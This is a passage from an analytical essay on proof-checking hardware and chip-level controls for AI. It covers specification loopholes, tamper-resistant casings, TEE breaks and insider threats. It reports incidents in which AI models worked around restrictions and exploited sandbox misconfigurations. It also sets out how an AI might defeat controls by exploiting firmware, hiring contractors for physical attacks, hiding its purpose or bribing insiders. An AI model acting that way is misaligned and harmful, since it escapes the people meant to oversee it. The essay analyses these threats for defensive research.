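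Disproving the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) would not by itself break any signature scheme in use. Signature schemes rely on more specific problems, such as factoring large numbers, and they need typical cases to be hard, whereas the ETH is about the worst cases of 3-SAT. Even a subexponential algorithm for the problem a scheme relies on need not break it. Mathematicians have had one for factoring for decades, and engineers responded by using longer keys.

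The new algorithms also give no practical speed-up. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that even the better of the method's two versions is an exhaustive search unless a puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Szeider also checked whether the formal statement that OpenAI had verified expresses the intended result, which the proof checker could not do, and found that it does, though with a somewhat weaker bound.

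In theory, though, the refutation does matter for cryptography, because an attacker can turn an attack into a 3-SAT puzzle. To find a 256-bit input that produces a given output from SHA-256, a common hash function, the attacker writes the function as a circuit and gives each logic gate a variable. A solution to the puzzle then reveals the input. The circuit has more than 100,000 gates, so to beat trying all 2²⁵⁶ inputs, an algorithm would have to solve the puzzle in fewer than 2 to the power *n*/390 steps, where *n* is the number of variables. The new algorithms are far too slow for that. But they do show that if a function's circuit grows only in proportion to its key, the number of steps needed to break it can't grow at a fully exponential rate as the key gets longer.

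People's failure to disprove a conjecture is weaker evidence for it once AI can do mathematics that people could not. The main evidence that factoring is hard, for example, is that many able people have tried to find a fast method and failed. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) had similar support for more than two decades.

An AI that is superhuman at cryptanalysis, the mathematics of code-breaking, could therefore defeat a signature scheme if a practical attack on it exists. If none exists, no level of AI will find one, and nobody currently knows which schemes have a practical attack. Like a shared software flaw, such an attack would take almost no effort to repeat on each further device, and the attacker could keep it secret.

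Designers can hedge by requiring two signatures based on unrelated problems, so that solving one is not enough to forge a message. They can also use signatures whose security depends only on a good hash function. For some purposes, they can avoid hardness assumptions. If the device and the authority share a random key and use it for only one message, some authentication codes keep a forger's chance of success below a fixed limit, whatever computing power the forger has.

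This would need little storage. A fresh 32-byte key for each daily permit comes to about 117 kilobytes per chip over ten years. With this scheme, even the physically limited adversary could not forge a permit by calculation. It could still steal the keys, which would now need protection at both ends.

### A program can obey its rule and still do harm

In the earlier example, a data centre's programs may send data only to approved addresses. A program could carry a valid proof that it obeys this rule and still design a virus and send the design to an approved customer. If the specification covers only where messages go, a program with a valid proof could also leak a secret through the timing of its permitted messages.

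Zac Hatfield-Dodds's *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes between the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof can show that the implementation meets the specification. It cannot show that the specification captures what people want, or that the real machine behaves like its model.

The second problem gets worse when a rule concerns the rest of the world. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, because that depends only on the program and the motors. But a proof that it will never trigger an unknown flaw in someone else's server would require a specification that describes that server exactly, including the flaw.

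Dickson builds the case against provable safety on limits of this sort. The first is that proofs concern symbols, not the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing to software.

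The second limitation Dickson describes is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would need to simulate the body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

Dickson's third limitation is that even a perfect model would need data about the starting conditions, which nobody has. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would produce about a million times as much data.

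These are strong objections to a machine that must prove its output harmless. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same point more bluntly, saying that proving DNA safe for humans would amount to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

The best reply is to use narrower rules. A DNA synthesiser can refuse any sequence that matches a list of known pathogens without simulating a body, since comparing sequences involves only symbols. The expiry dates and location limits that supporters would start with are similarly narrow. Tegmark and Omohundro also point out that a rule against accessing a computer without valid credentials is quite easy to specify.

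Where people cannot define the danger precisely, they can use a coarse rule that forbids much more than necessary. For example, a laboratory machine might be allowed to make only sequences from an approved catalogue. Designers would need to be confident that the approved sequences are safe, but would not need to understand every dangerous one.

| Kind of rule | What the model must cover | What the rule still permits |
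|---|---|---|
| Expiry date, or cap on computing power | A clock or a counter | Any harm done within the limit |
| List of approved addresses or designs | The list | Misuse of something on the list |
| List of banned pathogens | Known sequences and their close relatives | A dangerous sequence that nobody has listed |
| "No harm to people" | Bodies, minds and societies | Nothing harmful, but nobody can write it |

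A coarse rule blocks useful work as well as dangerous work. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's project list, Hatfield-Dodds asked readers, as an exercise, to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of the biologist Kevin Esvelt. A catalogue of approved sequences would be safe, but it would stop any scientist who needed a new sequence.

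Narrow rules address Dickson's first three limitations, but only by giving up the broad guarantee that a machine cannot do harm. When Omohundro defended a modest start, a commenter who had worked in cryptography replied that the field had taken decades to define much simpler ideas of security. The commenter saw little reason to expect AI-driven attacks to be easier to handle.

### Does computability theory rule out the whole scheme?

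A more sweeping objection is that no one can ever verify that a superintelligent AI is safe, because the problem is mathematically unsolvable. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, made this argument and attracted wide press coverage.

No procedure can examine every program and decide whether it will ever do something unsafe. If one could, it could also decide whether any harmless program P finishes, because a new program that runs P and then performs an unsafe action is unsafe exactly when P finishes. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no procedure can decide for every program whether it finishes. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to essentially every interesting property of what programs do.

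*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, accepts the theorem but not the conclusion. Rice's theorem rules out a method of analysis that works for every program, but engineers care about particular programs and can write them so that they are easy to analyse. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

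Proof-checking hardware only checks the proof that the AI supplies, so it never has to decide whether a program is safe, and the check always finishes. An unsafe program has no valid proof, so it does not run. The device also blocks a safe program if the AI cannot find a proof for it. The theorem therefore makes the scheme reject some safe programs, but does not make it accept any unsafe ones.

An AI that writes and runs new programs as it works remains a difficulty. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would do this in ways nobody could predict. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Another option is to require a separate proof for each new program. Designers can also prove properties of the enclosure, such as that no program inside it can reach the network, without predicting what those programs will compute.

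Computability theory therefore does not rule out the gate. It also does not help with the specification, because the theorem applies to any definition of "unsafe", good or bad.

### How capable an AI must be to find a loophole

Several incidents from 2026 show that AI models already get around restrictions. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

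A month earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In one follow-up test, researchers edited the record of an incident to add stronger signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still went ahead. The models never tried to hide what they had done, kept to the exercises they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop. The incidents are relevant here partly because the models were not pursuing a secret plan. An AI with no desire to escape may still look for gaps in a rule if the rule makes its task difficult.

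Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* offers the closest parallel to a proof gate. The company searched records of recent evaluations for cases in which a model had broken out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. It found none among the evaluations that ran inside its sandbox software, but models had made use of various mistakes in how people had configured the sandbox. None of these led to a break-in elsewhere. The models may not have tried very hard to break out, so the findings are better evidence about configuration mistakes than about the strength of the sandbox software.

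None of those restrictions was a formal specification that experts had reviewed line by line. Research on logic bugs is slightly closer to that case. A logic bug occurs when software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. It rarely causes a crash or anything else an automated tool would detect, so finding one requires working out what the designers meant. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs. The simplest methods worked best, so an attacker could try the same thing on a specification without elaborate equipment.

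Current frontier AI can probably find loopholes in broad or hastily written rules. Finding one in a narrow specification that specialists have checked would more likely take expert-level AI in the relevant field. For example, to find a permitted chemical process that causes harm, an AI would have to know chemistry as well as logic. Organisation-scale AI could search more thoroughly, since thousands of copies can divide the work. A very simple rule, such as a fixed expiry date, may have no loophole for AI at any level to find, so the AI would have to do its harm before that date.

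Defenders can use the same AI models to attack a draft specification before they install it. Going first is an advantage, but an attacker needs only one serious loophole that the defenders missed. If a specification has 20 serious loopholes and the defenders have a 95% chance of finding each, independently of the others, the chance that they find them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

A loophole also works on every device that uses the same rule. To close it, the defenders need to write a better rule, get it approved and install it on every device. If that takes months, even a slow search for loopholes can succeed.

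### Has AI help come too late?

Dickson's fourth limitation is timing. Dickson expected major help with modelling and specification, the hardest parts of the project, to come only once superintelligence existed, if at all. By then the dangerous systems would already exist. Experts have put millions of hours into modelling physics and biology, so Dickson doubted that human-level AI, which would amount to more experts, would make a dramatic difference. Tegmark and Omohundro had a related worry about their own plan, that an AI might need to reach human level or beyond before it could turn its own knowledge into code that people can verify.

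AI is already helping to prove properties of software. The standard example of human effort is seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a verified C compiler, among the other landmarks. CompCert took about three person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries.

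According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof in Rocq, a language similar in purpose to Lean. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. While writing the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzzing (testing with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs) had missed.

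Most of the new proofs establish something weaker than the seL4 proof, which shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that a program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An image library that always returned the wrong picture could therefore pass. The proofs cover 239 ways of running the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

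The weaker property is still worth having. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory errors. OpenNET also reports a proof, closer to the one for seL4, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows its published standard.

In both cases, though, people had already done much of the specifying. Claude converted existing fuzzing tests into formal statements, and the zlib standard dates from 1996. No such document exists for "this DNA is harmless". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, see the bottleneck across the industry moving to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification and thinks AI has made it mainstream, but does not feel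 much more confident in a system on hearing that it has been verified, because people mean too many different things by the word.

Dickson was therefore too pessimistic about proofs but has so far been right about models. Frontier AI can already help build a trustworthy checker, verify the software around it and supply proofs for many ordinary programs. In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested that within two years an AI tool might take a list of requirements and produce a verified program in an afternoon. That now looks reasonable for small programs with clear requirements. They also described a hopeful scenario in which the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. This has not happened, since people still have to adopt the verified versions.

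### The cost of requiring proofs

Even if proofs took no effort to produce, a rule that allows only proven programs to run could put its users at a disadvantage. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that hand-designed or AI-designed software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks where machine learning does best. The most useful programs would then be neural networks, and it is very hard to prove anything about them. Even a small language model has billions of numerical weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Proofs that treat the weights as exact real numbers also don't apply to the network as it actually runs, because computers round them.

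Tegmark and Omohundro expected no such penalty. They argued that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn, and that once a network has learned a method, ordinary code could carry it out just as fast. They pointed to simple numerical tasks at which traditional methods already beat networks. They may be right about many individual skills. But the strongest AI systems of late 2026 are still neural networks, and nobody has turned one into verified code of similar ability.

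Checking only the actions, as in the Airlock, avoids most of this problem, since it works however messy the network is. The difficulty then depends on the action. Proving that a payment stays within a budget is easy. For an action whose effects nobody can model, such as giving advice to a stranger or testing a new drug, there may be no proof, and the device will block the action. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people can stay safe by building only limited tools. A user can ask such a tool what to do next, pass the answer to a robot and repeat, which turns the tool into an agent with a few lines of code. If each answer is harmless by itself, the checker would have to consider the whole sequence.

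Stricter rules make loopholes harder to find, but because the device then refuses more useful programs, they also make ungated hardware more valuable.

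## The chip, its firmware and its tamper-resistant casing

Dickson's fifth limitation is that a proof about a machine's design does not show that a particular machine follows that design. Suppose a DNA synthesiser comes with a valid proof that machines of its design cannot make certain pathogens. The buyer still has to establish that their machine matches the design, with every transistor in place and no hidden extra parts. Anyone can recheck the proof on their own computer, but checking the machine that thoroughly would require its full plans and probably taking it apart. Customers who use the machine over the internet cannot inspect it at all. Dickson concluded that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspection.

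Engineers have two partial answers. The first, which Petrie suggests, is for auditors to take apart and image a random sample of finished chips. If someone has altered 1% of a fleet of 10,000 chips and the auditors examine 300, they have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing every altered chip. If someone has altered only one chip, the same audit has a 97% chance of missing it. Sampling therefore suits rules about large training runs better than rules that one chip could break. It also can't detect tampering after the audit, and it may miss a flaw that someone planted in the design before manufacture.

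The second answer is remote attestation, which the Airlock also relies on. A chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a report of the software it is running. Inspectors can request a report every day without visiting, but the signature shows only that whoever made the report had the key. If the chip's owner can extract the key, they can send the same report from an unprotected computer. Dickson's question then becomes whether a device on its owner's workbench can keep a secret from the owner and still enforce a rule on them.

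### A second processor that sees all the data

In the strongest version of FlexHEG that Petrie and Aarne describe, all data and instructions reach the AI chip through the second processor, or guarantee processor. This arrangement, which they call an interlock, lets the guarantee processor block forbidden work without relying on accurate reports from the AI chip.

The interlock also encrypts whatever leaves the casing and so controls which other chips can read it. This matters because a large training run is spread over thousands of chips, and each one, seen alone, seems to be doing routine matrix multiplication. The guarantee processors therefore have to share information to work out what the whole cluster is computing. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all the traffic on the fast links between neighbouring H100 chips would take about 3% of a chip's computing power, and that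 encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its own memory would take about 11%.

A separate processor is also easier to trust than the AI chip because it can be small and slow, and its makers can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers and putting the processors' outputs to a vote, so that one faulty or compromised processor cannot determine the result. They propose that each processor have about 1/192 of the computing power of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, which should be ample for a small proof checker.

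Software alone could in principle do some of this work. For example, a developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a computation followed a rule. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI and warns that, without protection in the hardware, many cheap ways to tamper exist.

### What the casing does when someone opens it

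The casing's walls can contain a fine mesh of conductors. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, which sets off an alarm. Other sensors can detect laser light, radiation, odd voltages and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps them running while the device is unplugged, since an attacker could otherwise wait until it was in a warehouse and open it there undetected. Petrie and Aarne propose letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that disabling one would not prevent it.

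The response can take three forms, and they protect against different things.

| Response | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leave visible evidence | Rules that inspectors enforce later | Use of the chip by an owner who no longer fears inspectors |
| Erase the secret keys | Encrypted data, and the honesty of signed reports | Use of the chip, if it can run without the keys |
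| Destroy the chip | Rules about all future use | Attacks that get past the sensors, and losses from false alarms |

Erasing the keys could also disable a chip if its essential firmware (the low-level software built into a device) existed only in encrypted form. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker with one unencrypted copy of the firmware could revive every chip of that type, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. For rules about future use, they therefore prefer permanent damage. A charged capacitor could send a destructive voltage through the chip, or an alarm could trip thousands of one-way electrical switches built into its circuits. A more experimental option is to coat the chip with a material that burns through it.

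Heat makes tamper-resistant casings harder to build for AI chips than for the small security processors that have used them for decades. A single Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the casing, and every opening is a possible way in for an attacker. Frequent repairs are another problem. Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 chips, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones. A casing around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one around each chip, but technicians would need to open it more often, and an attacker who got in once would reach dozens of chips.

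There is little public evidence on how strong the best casings are. As of April 2025, four devices on sale held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for security hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers disclose little about how the casings work, so outsiders struggle to assess them. Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best current casings, at an unknown cost per device. If so, an organisation-scale AI that had hired the right laboratory could probably open one too.

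### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switches spread the protection across the chip. Thousands of "security blocks" each control a small but essential piece of logic, such as a switch that routes data left or right. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, which signs a licence for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance, which falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, or the power goes off, the logic stops working until a new licence arrives. The design needs no "off" signal, which might never reach a chip hidden in a shielded room.

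A block stores only the issuer's public key, so it contains no secret to steal. Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then use at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or about 0.5%.

Having so many blocks is meant to make it unlikely that an attacker could defeat them all. If an attacker has a 0.999 chance of defeating any given block and the attempts are independent, the chance of defeating all 10,000 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. An attacker who tried this on 10,000 chips would on average unlock fewer than one.

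This calculation assumes that the attacker has to defeat every block. Petrie says so in one place, but writes elsewhere that defeating the majority would be enough. If the attacker had a 0.999 chance of defeating each block, about 10 blocks would survive on an average chip. If the attacker could still use a chip with up to 20 working blocks, the attack would succeed on about 99.8% of chips. Some tolerance is realistic, because manufacturers routinely sell large chips with a few faulty sections switched off. Designers would have to place the blocks where no useful computation could avoid them, and Petrie recommends auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks control every path.

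The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently. If every block has the same mistake in its signature check, an attacker who finds it can defeat them all. If there is a 1% chance that such a flaw exists and that the attacker finds it, the chance of unlocking a chip is at least 1%, more than 200 times the earlier figure. Adding blocks would not reduce that 1%, and the same attack would work on every other chip of that design. A physical disturbance, such as a jolt to the power supply, might also upset many blocks at once, so Petrie would randomise when each block makes its check.

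Petrie's main remedy for shared flaws is to mix several kinds of block on each chip:

- Some would use a stored counter instead of a random number generator.
- Some would use a different type of cryptography, including types meant to resist quantum computers.
- Some would use no cryptography. They would share 10,000 secret bits with the issuer, and each monthly licence would have to include 50 of them.

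Using different kinds of block helps only if the chip can't work without all of them, and the kinds that store secrets give an attacker something to extract. Formal verification could also help, because a 40,000-transistor circuit is small enough to be a good candidate for a complete proof of its logic, though the proof would not cover a laser attack.

These blocks check licences, not proofs. To turn them into proof-checking hardware, designers would need a proof checker that issued a licence for each program it accepted. This would fit Petrie's suggestion that future licences might apply only to approved workloads. But an attacker who controlled the checker could then unlock all 10,000 blocks without touching any of them. FlexHEG has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, as Ansari notes. Its single guarantee processor is easier to enclose than the scattered blocks, which have no common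 casing, but it lacks their redundancy, so everything depends on it.

### How close the designs are to production

In April 2026 Ansari rated both FlexHEG and embedded off-switches as requiring research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) also notes that full governance built into chips is not yet available for most hardware.

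FlexHEG had an early demonstration in November 2024, when its projects also received about $4 million. One prototype measured a chip's power use in fine detail, but the full design requires far more. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reported in early 2026 that no FlexHEG projects were active and that progress seemed to have stalled, because hardware security costs a lot and brings in little revenue. Two start-ups were working on related parts. Tamper Sec was developing physical protection that could be added to existing servers, and Earendil was working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it.

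Petrie and Aarne had hoped for deployment at scale by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the second half of the decade, but that now looks out of reach. They estimated that fully integrated hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts serious work. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* puts wide deployment of tamper-proof chips at around 2032 to 2037, if funding and cooperation from chip makers came immediately. Add-on devices that only reveal tampering could be in wide use by about 2029 to 2033. AI might speed up the design work, but factories would still have to make the chips and data centres would still have to install them.

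### Flaws that an AI can reach remotely

An AI can attack firmware without physically handling the target chip. It can study a copy of the code on its own computers and test ideas on a simulator or a rented chip. This sets off no alarm until the AI uses the result, so most of the attack is finished before the defenders can start to respond.

Current frontier AI is already good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is the main skill involved. The evidence includes bugs that Claude found in open-source libraries and attacks that Anthropic's models made on real systems. Neither involved the firmware of an AI chip, which is harder to obtain and test, but much firmware has the same kinds of flaw as other software. An unverified guarantee processor should therefore count as vulnerable to current frontier AI, or at best only to expert-level AI.

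Chip makers use secure boot, which lets a device run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature, and rollback protection, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. Petrie and Aarne report that some of the security code on NVIDIA's chips appears to be formally verified, and all of a guarantee processor's firmware could be. If the proof covered the right properties, even an AI that was superhuman at finding software flaws would have to attack something other than the firmware.

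An AI might look for flaws in the chip and firmware that the proof relies on. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The researchers first ran their own code on the small security processor inside the chip, then exploited weak access controls to read a root secret stored in the chip's fuses. The chip uses this secret to derive the keys with which it proves what firmware it is running. A firmware update can fix these flaws, but it cannot replace a secret that an attacker has already copied.

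Flaws in chips can go unnoticed for years. In 2024, Omohundro pointed to the newly announced "Sinkclose" flaw, which people had missed in AMD chips since 2006. The fact that nobody has found a flaw in a design is therefore poor evidence that it is safe from thousands of AI copies that can read it line by line.

Some software attacks work by physically disturbing the chip. In the best-known case, Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of memory so often that bits change in a neighbouring row. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) groups it with attacks that exploit a processor's controls over its voltage and speed. A proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stores in it, so a program with a valid proof might still corrupt nearby memory. Omohundro thinks a full solution would need a formal model of the memory chip's electromagnetism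 and materials, which could identify every dangerous access pattern. Software tools could then rewrite programs to avoid those patterns.

Side channels pose a similar problem. These are unintended signals, such as variations in timing or power use, that reveal what a device is computing. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay sympathetic to formal verification, acknowledges that side channels remain after a proof has closed the gap between a program and its specification. An AI would probably need expert-level skill in hardware security, and real chips to measure, to find a new side channel in a well-designed guarantee processor. Attackers can exploit many side channels, including those based on timing, without physical access.

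The defenders' response time matters as much as the attacker's skill. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each new licence should require a minimum firmware version, so that owners cannot ignore a security update indefinitely. If licences last three months, an owner who wants to keep a flaw can still do so for up to three months after the fix is released. Daily licences would shorten the delay but make the chips more dependent on the licence issuer.

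### Recent breaks of secure processors

Confidential computing is the closest these ideas have come to a field test. Many server processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area meant to hide code and data even from whoever runs the machine, and to produce signed attestation reports. Academic researchers broke several TEEs in 2025 and 2026.

| Attack | Disclosed | Access needed | Equipment cost | What it defeated |
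|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Physical access to the memory | Under $1,000 | Signing key of Intel's SGX |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Physical access to the memory | Low | Secrets in protected memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access to the memory, and control of the operating system's kernel | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys on current Intel and AMD servers |
| EPYC Milan attack | May 2026 | Software only | No special equipment | Root secret of the processor |

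The first three attacks use a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers obtained a working signing key in under 45 minutes. They then used forged reports to join a blockchain's test network and received its central secret. TEE.fail extended the approach to newer memory and processors. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes it as a three-minute attack, after which the protections of all three major chip makers can no longer be trusted. NVIDIA's protection also fails because its attestation relies partly on the server's main processor. The researchers ran GPU work outside the protected environment and still passed NVIDIA's check.

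The equipment was within a hobbyist's budget, and the methods are public. Current frontier AI would not have to invent anything to use them, but it would need control of the server's software and a person to fit the device. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt their memory. Manufacturers can correct this only by changing the hardware, so servers already in use will stay exposed.

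Supporters of FlexHEG can reasonably reply that none of these machines had a tamper-responsive casing. NVIDIA does not claim that its confidential computing withstands sophisticated physical tampering. If the memory and processor were sealed in the same enclosure, nobody could insert a device between them without setting off the sensors. The 2025 attacks strengthen the argument for a casing and show that attestation without one is weak evidence about a machine that an opponent controls.

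*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because strangers can't get at the memory. That helps a cloud company whose customers might attack it, but not an inspector who suspects the cloud company, because the company employs the guards. The EPYC Milan attack is worse for both, because it is carried out in software, which guards and a casing would not stop.

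### Physical attacks need hands

*Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* also describes more demanding physical methods. Attackers can disturb a chip with lasers or electromagnetic pulses, or read it with ion beams and other equipment that the industry uses to diagnose faulty chips. An AI could plan such work, interpret the images and tell a technician what to try next. As of late 2026, though, it would have to hire people to do the laboratory work, or control a laboratory that people have already fitted with suitable robots.

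An AI that hires people to carry out a physical attack has some of the same weak points as a human conspiracy, because each person may ask questions, make mistakes or go to the police. The AI could hide its purpose by dividing the work among contractors who each see one harmless-looking task. This would work better for fitting a cheap device in a server than for months of experiments on restricted chips.

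An attacker who succeeds once also learns little about the cost of the next 10,000 devices. Petrie and Aarne say that whether a physical attack can scale depends on how often the alteration works, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each device takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technician can open one casing a day and ruins half the chips. An attacker who wants 10,000 working chips must start with 20,000, and a team of 50 would need 400 working days, which would give inspectors more than a year to notice. At $30,000 a chip, the ruined half would cost $300 million.

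With an attack that takes three minutes per server, one person could attack 10,000 servers in 500 hours. The casing has to stretch those three minutes into days or weeks, because needing physical access does not by itself make an attack slow.

The number of chips an attacker must break into also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to run forbidden work on chips that block it must alter each one. But a single stolen key may be enough to sign false attestation reports for many unprotected machines, at least until inspectors notice that one chip appears to be in several places. Enforcement inside the chip is therefore harder to defeat at scale than reporting, even when both depend on the same casing.

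Current frontier AI with a hired helper could probably defeat one of today's servers if it had no tamper-resistant casing. Defeating a fleet of chips with good casings and verified firmware would more likely require organisation-scale AI, and even then the physical work might take too long. These estimates would change immediately if someone found a flaw in all the chips that attackers could exploit through software.

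### A bet on an unpickable lock

In the discussion with Hatfield-Dodds, Omohundro set a much higher standard for the casing. A provable contract would "sense any form of physical tampering" and erase its keys so nobody could extract the information inside. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can model physical systems precisely enough for proofs to apply to them, and the mechanical lock was one of the projects meant to show how.

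Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" before betting against it, and Goldhaber, a supporter, accepted the bet. The bet's second stage applies only if the three verified locks exist by the end of 2026. Experts would then have until the end of 2027 to pick one of them open. Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds.

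The design must allow at least a thousand different secure keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each side gives half its stake to charity. Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, agreed to arbitrate and expected to follow the team's majority view.

Goldhaber staked $1,000 against $10,000, so the bet was worth taking only if the chance of winning was better than 1 in 11, or about 9%. Goldhaber lowered the estimate to below 10% but did not concede, because it was still unclear how much AI alone might speed things up. By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the first deadline, nobody had publicly announced a verified lock, so Hatfield-Dodds was on course to win.

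In Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026), a lock picker opens a supposedly unpickable lock after a little over an hour of filing. The maker had added a plastic pin to frustrate that kind of attack, but it made little difference. The lock had no formal proof, so its failure is not evidence against using proofs, but it does show that a designer can anticipate an attack and still underestimate it.

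A proof would have to start with a definition of "pick", and one commenter on the bet argued that writing this definition was a large part of the problem. The lock is also an easy case, because its proof can ignore drills, acid and X-rays. An AI chip's casing has to deal with all three while letting out more than a kilowatt of heat. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that such physical proofs would require quantum chemistry and are "wildly past the state of the art".

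No example supports the claim that a casing will detect every attack by the physically limited adversary. Designers could prove something narrower, for instance that nobody can pass a probe of a given size through the mesh without measurably changing the mesh's resistance. That proof would not rule out an attacker reading the chip's secrets from its power use without opening the casing.

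## Insiders who hold keys, passes or maintenance access

Even a chip with a flawless checker and casing will run a forbidden program if someone authorises it with the right keys. Petrie lists theft of the authorisation keys as an attack that bypasses the off-switches completely, because the thief can issue unlimited valid licences. FlexHEG has the same weakness, since its guarantee processor accepts new rules from anyone who presents enough valid signatures.

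| Person | What they could give away | How far the damage reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of a signing key | Licences, or approval of a weaker rule | Every chip that trusts the key |
| Firmware maintainer | An update with a hidden flaw, or an unencrypted copy of the firmware | Every chip of that model |
| Data-centre technician | Time alone with a machine, or a working chip listed as broken | One rack at a time |
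| Inspector | The date of a surprise visit, or a false report | Every site the inspector covers |
| Factory worker | Secrets written into chips, or chips taken before anyone fits a checker | A batch or a production run |

The chip's design affects how much of a threat some of these insiders pose. Petrie's main type of security block gives factory workers no secret to leak. Other types share secrets with the licence issuer, so someone has to record those secrets and guard them for years. Petrie and Aarne note that if the guarantee processor is a separate part rather than built into the AI chip, thieves could more easily divert chips before it is installed.

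### Deception, bribery, coercion and willing help

An attacker can deceive an insider, bribe them, threaten them, or find one who wants to help. Human criminals and spies already do all four, so none requires more than human ability.

An attacker can spend years gaining maintenance access. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked volunteer in charge to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 added a back door. A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, discovered it only because some logins were taking half a second too long. Nothing suggests that Jia Tan was an AI, but the whole operation consisted of writing code and emails, which an expert-level AI could do.

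Bribery can work on people with modest pay and broad access. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid overseas support staff to copy customer data. An AI with money could bribe insiders in the same way.

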